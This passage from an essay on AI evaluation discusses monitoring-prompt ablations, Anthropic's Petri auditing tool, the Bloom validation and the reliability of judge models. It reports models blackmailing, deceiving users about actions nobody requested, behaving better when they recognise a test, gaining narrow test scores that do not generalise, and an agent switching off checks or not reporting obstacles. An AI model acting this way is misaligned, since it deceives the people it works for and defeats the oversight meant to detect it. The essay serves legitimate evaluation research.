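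The closest test of Kahneman's advice to delay the overall judgement is Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026). It first gave three judges long instructions to list every possible violation, analyse each one and only then give a severity score, and then removed one part of the instructions at a time. With the full instructions, the judges' scores were off by 0.975 points on average, and changes of less than about 0.04 points could be due to chance.

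| Part removed | Change in average error |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning before the score | +0.254 |
| Description of each severity level | +0.084 |
| Worked example | +0.045 |
| Questions about the context | −0.017 |
| Lists of acceptable and unacceptable acts | −0.028 |

Having judges work through the evidence in writing helped most. Lists of acceptable and unacceptable acts did not help, and judges told to use their own judgement did at least as well without them. The written steps helped more when the models' built-in reasoning was off. Removing the entire procedure then raised the average error by 0.33 points, compared with 0.06 when reasoning was set to high.

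The judges still gave one score per session, so the experiment tests the effect of gathering evidence first, not of scoring aspects separately. The reference scores also came from models. The researchers agreed with them in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand, but the severity scale had been used to produce those scores, so it is less surprising that the scale was useful here.

### How Petri audits a model

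The tests so far use finished trajectories. An audit instead creates new situations to see what a model will do. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates this:

1. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. For instance, the model might find evidence of wrongdoing while summarising a company's documents.
2. An auditor model plays the users and invents the tools and their replies. It adapts to what the tested model does and can go back to try another approach.
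3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on many dimensions, such as deception, flattery and attempts to avoid shutdown.
4. People use the scores to choose which transcripts to read.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version of Petri, which has 38 dimensions. The judge scores each from 1 to 10 and cites the messages that support its score. Some dimensions are narrow, such as blackmail, while others are deliberately broad. According to *Scorer*, part of Petri's earlier documentation, one covers anything that warrants attention for any reason. Petri therefore combines separate criteria with something close to an overall impression, so it may catch misconduct that no one listed.

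The dimensions also overlap, so one act of blackmail could raise the scores for blackmail, manipulation and concerning behaviour. Counting one act several times would be a serious fault in a weighted sum, but it matters less in a search, where it only moves the transcript higher in the list.

Average scores can hide rare misconduct, so they are a poor substitute for reading the transcripts. If one transcript out of 362 scores 10 on a dimension and the rest score 1, the average is 1.02. Absolute averages also depend on how many scenarios give the model an opportunity to misbehave, a number that Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) calls largely arbitrary. Comparing models on the same scenarios is more meaningful.

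Reading transcripts can also reveal how different kinds of misconduct are connected. Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users, and researchers who read its transcripts found that it often took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. In another investigation, Anthropic found models trying to report "wrongdoing" as harmless as putting sugar in candy. These cases suggest that a high whistleblowing score sometimes reflects models following a familiar story rather than concern for the public.

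### How far people can trust the audit scores

For each model tested in Petri 2.0, Anthropic had two auditors each run 181 scenarios, and three judge models from different companies scored all 362 transcripts. Using three judges limits the effect of one judge's harshness, but agreement between them doesn't establish accuracy, and the release reports no comparison with human labels. *Scorer* tells users who write their own dimensions to check a sample by hand, because a judge model may interpret a dimension differently from the user who wrote it.

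Bloom, a related tool that measures one chosen behaviour across many scenarios, has some human validation. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The human and model rankings correlated at 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions using mistakes made by these two models, so the figures may overstate how closely the models agree with human scorers.

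In another test, Gupta and colleagues secretly instructed models to behave oddly in ten different ways. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from ordinary models. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as often. These results support using judge models to measure a single, well-described behaviour. A judge that scores 38 dimensions may be less accurate, as some judges in Peng and colleagues' tests were when they handled several criteria in one call.

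Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Developers publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to *Petri*, an online summary of the tool, the tests of Claude Mythos Preview used auditors from two companies and judges from three, and averaged their scores. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that a company with models in the comparison no longer controls the test.

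### Awareness of being evaluated

Even accurate audit scores can understate a model's misconduct in real use if the model behaves better because it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour in Petri's first comparison, slightly below GPT-5. But it tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this complicated the comparison.

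For Petri 2.0, researchers tried to make the scenarios more realistic by rewriting them with more concrete background and adding a separate model that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a new version if one seems implausible. Among Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 47%, compared with 22% for the rewriting alone and 37% for the checks alone. These figures count only cases in which the model mentioned the test in its reasoning, so they may miss cases in which it recognised the test without mentioning it.

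Making the tests more realistic also led several models to take fewer unrequested actions, apparently because the opportunities for misconduct came later and among more routine material. Some models missed them. A lower misconduct score can therefore mean that the model behaved well, recognised the test or missed the opportunity. Scoring more dimensions separately won't show which explanation is right, because the judge can assess only the behaviour that the test produced. Anthropic has added an option to run the tests with a model's real instructions and surrounding software, which should make the tests harder to distinguish from normal use.

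### Good scores that do not carry over

Training can also improve a test score without improving conduct elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on cases similar to the fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had resorted to blackmail. The models' scores on those dilemmas improved, but separate audits showed no such improvement. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, reducing the model's own misconduct on the test to almost nothing even though the training material looked quite different from the test. A developer who watched only the test score could have mistaken the narrow improvement for a general one.

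This resembles the gaming in the training experiments with rubrics, but the cause may be different. A model may have learned the right response to one kind of story, and little else, without finding a weakness in the judge.

One aspect of conduct can also improve while another gets worse. For example, a new version of the database agent might switch off fewer checks but more often fail to report obstacles that stopped its work, such as a missing file. A single average could hide this trade-off, which is a good reason to report the results separately, whatever the training method.

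A good score for one model also doesn't mean that others from the same developer will score well. Anthropic's first comparison using Petri scored misaligned behaviour from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged about 0.15, while its GPT-4o averaged more than 0.4.

None of these results can show whether scoring by separate criteria makes models behave better or worse. Kutasov and colleagues compared kinds of training material, and Petri's comparisons cover models from different companies, which may differ in size, data and rewards. To isolate the effect of separate scores, a developer would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same judge, rewarding some for criterion scores and others for an overall verdict. Auditing both groups on scenarios absent from their training could then show which copies behaved better.
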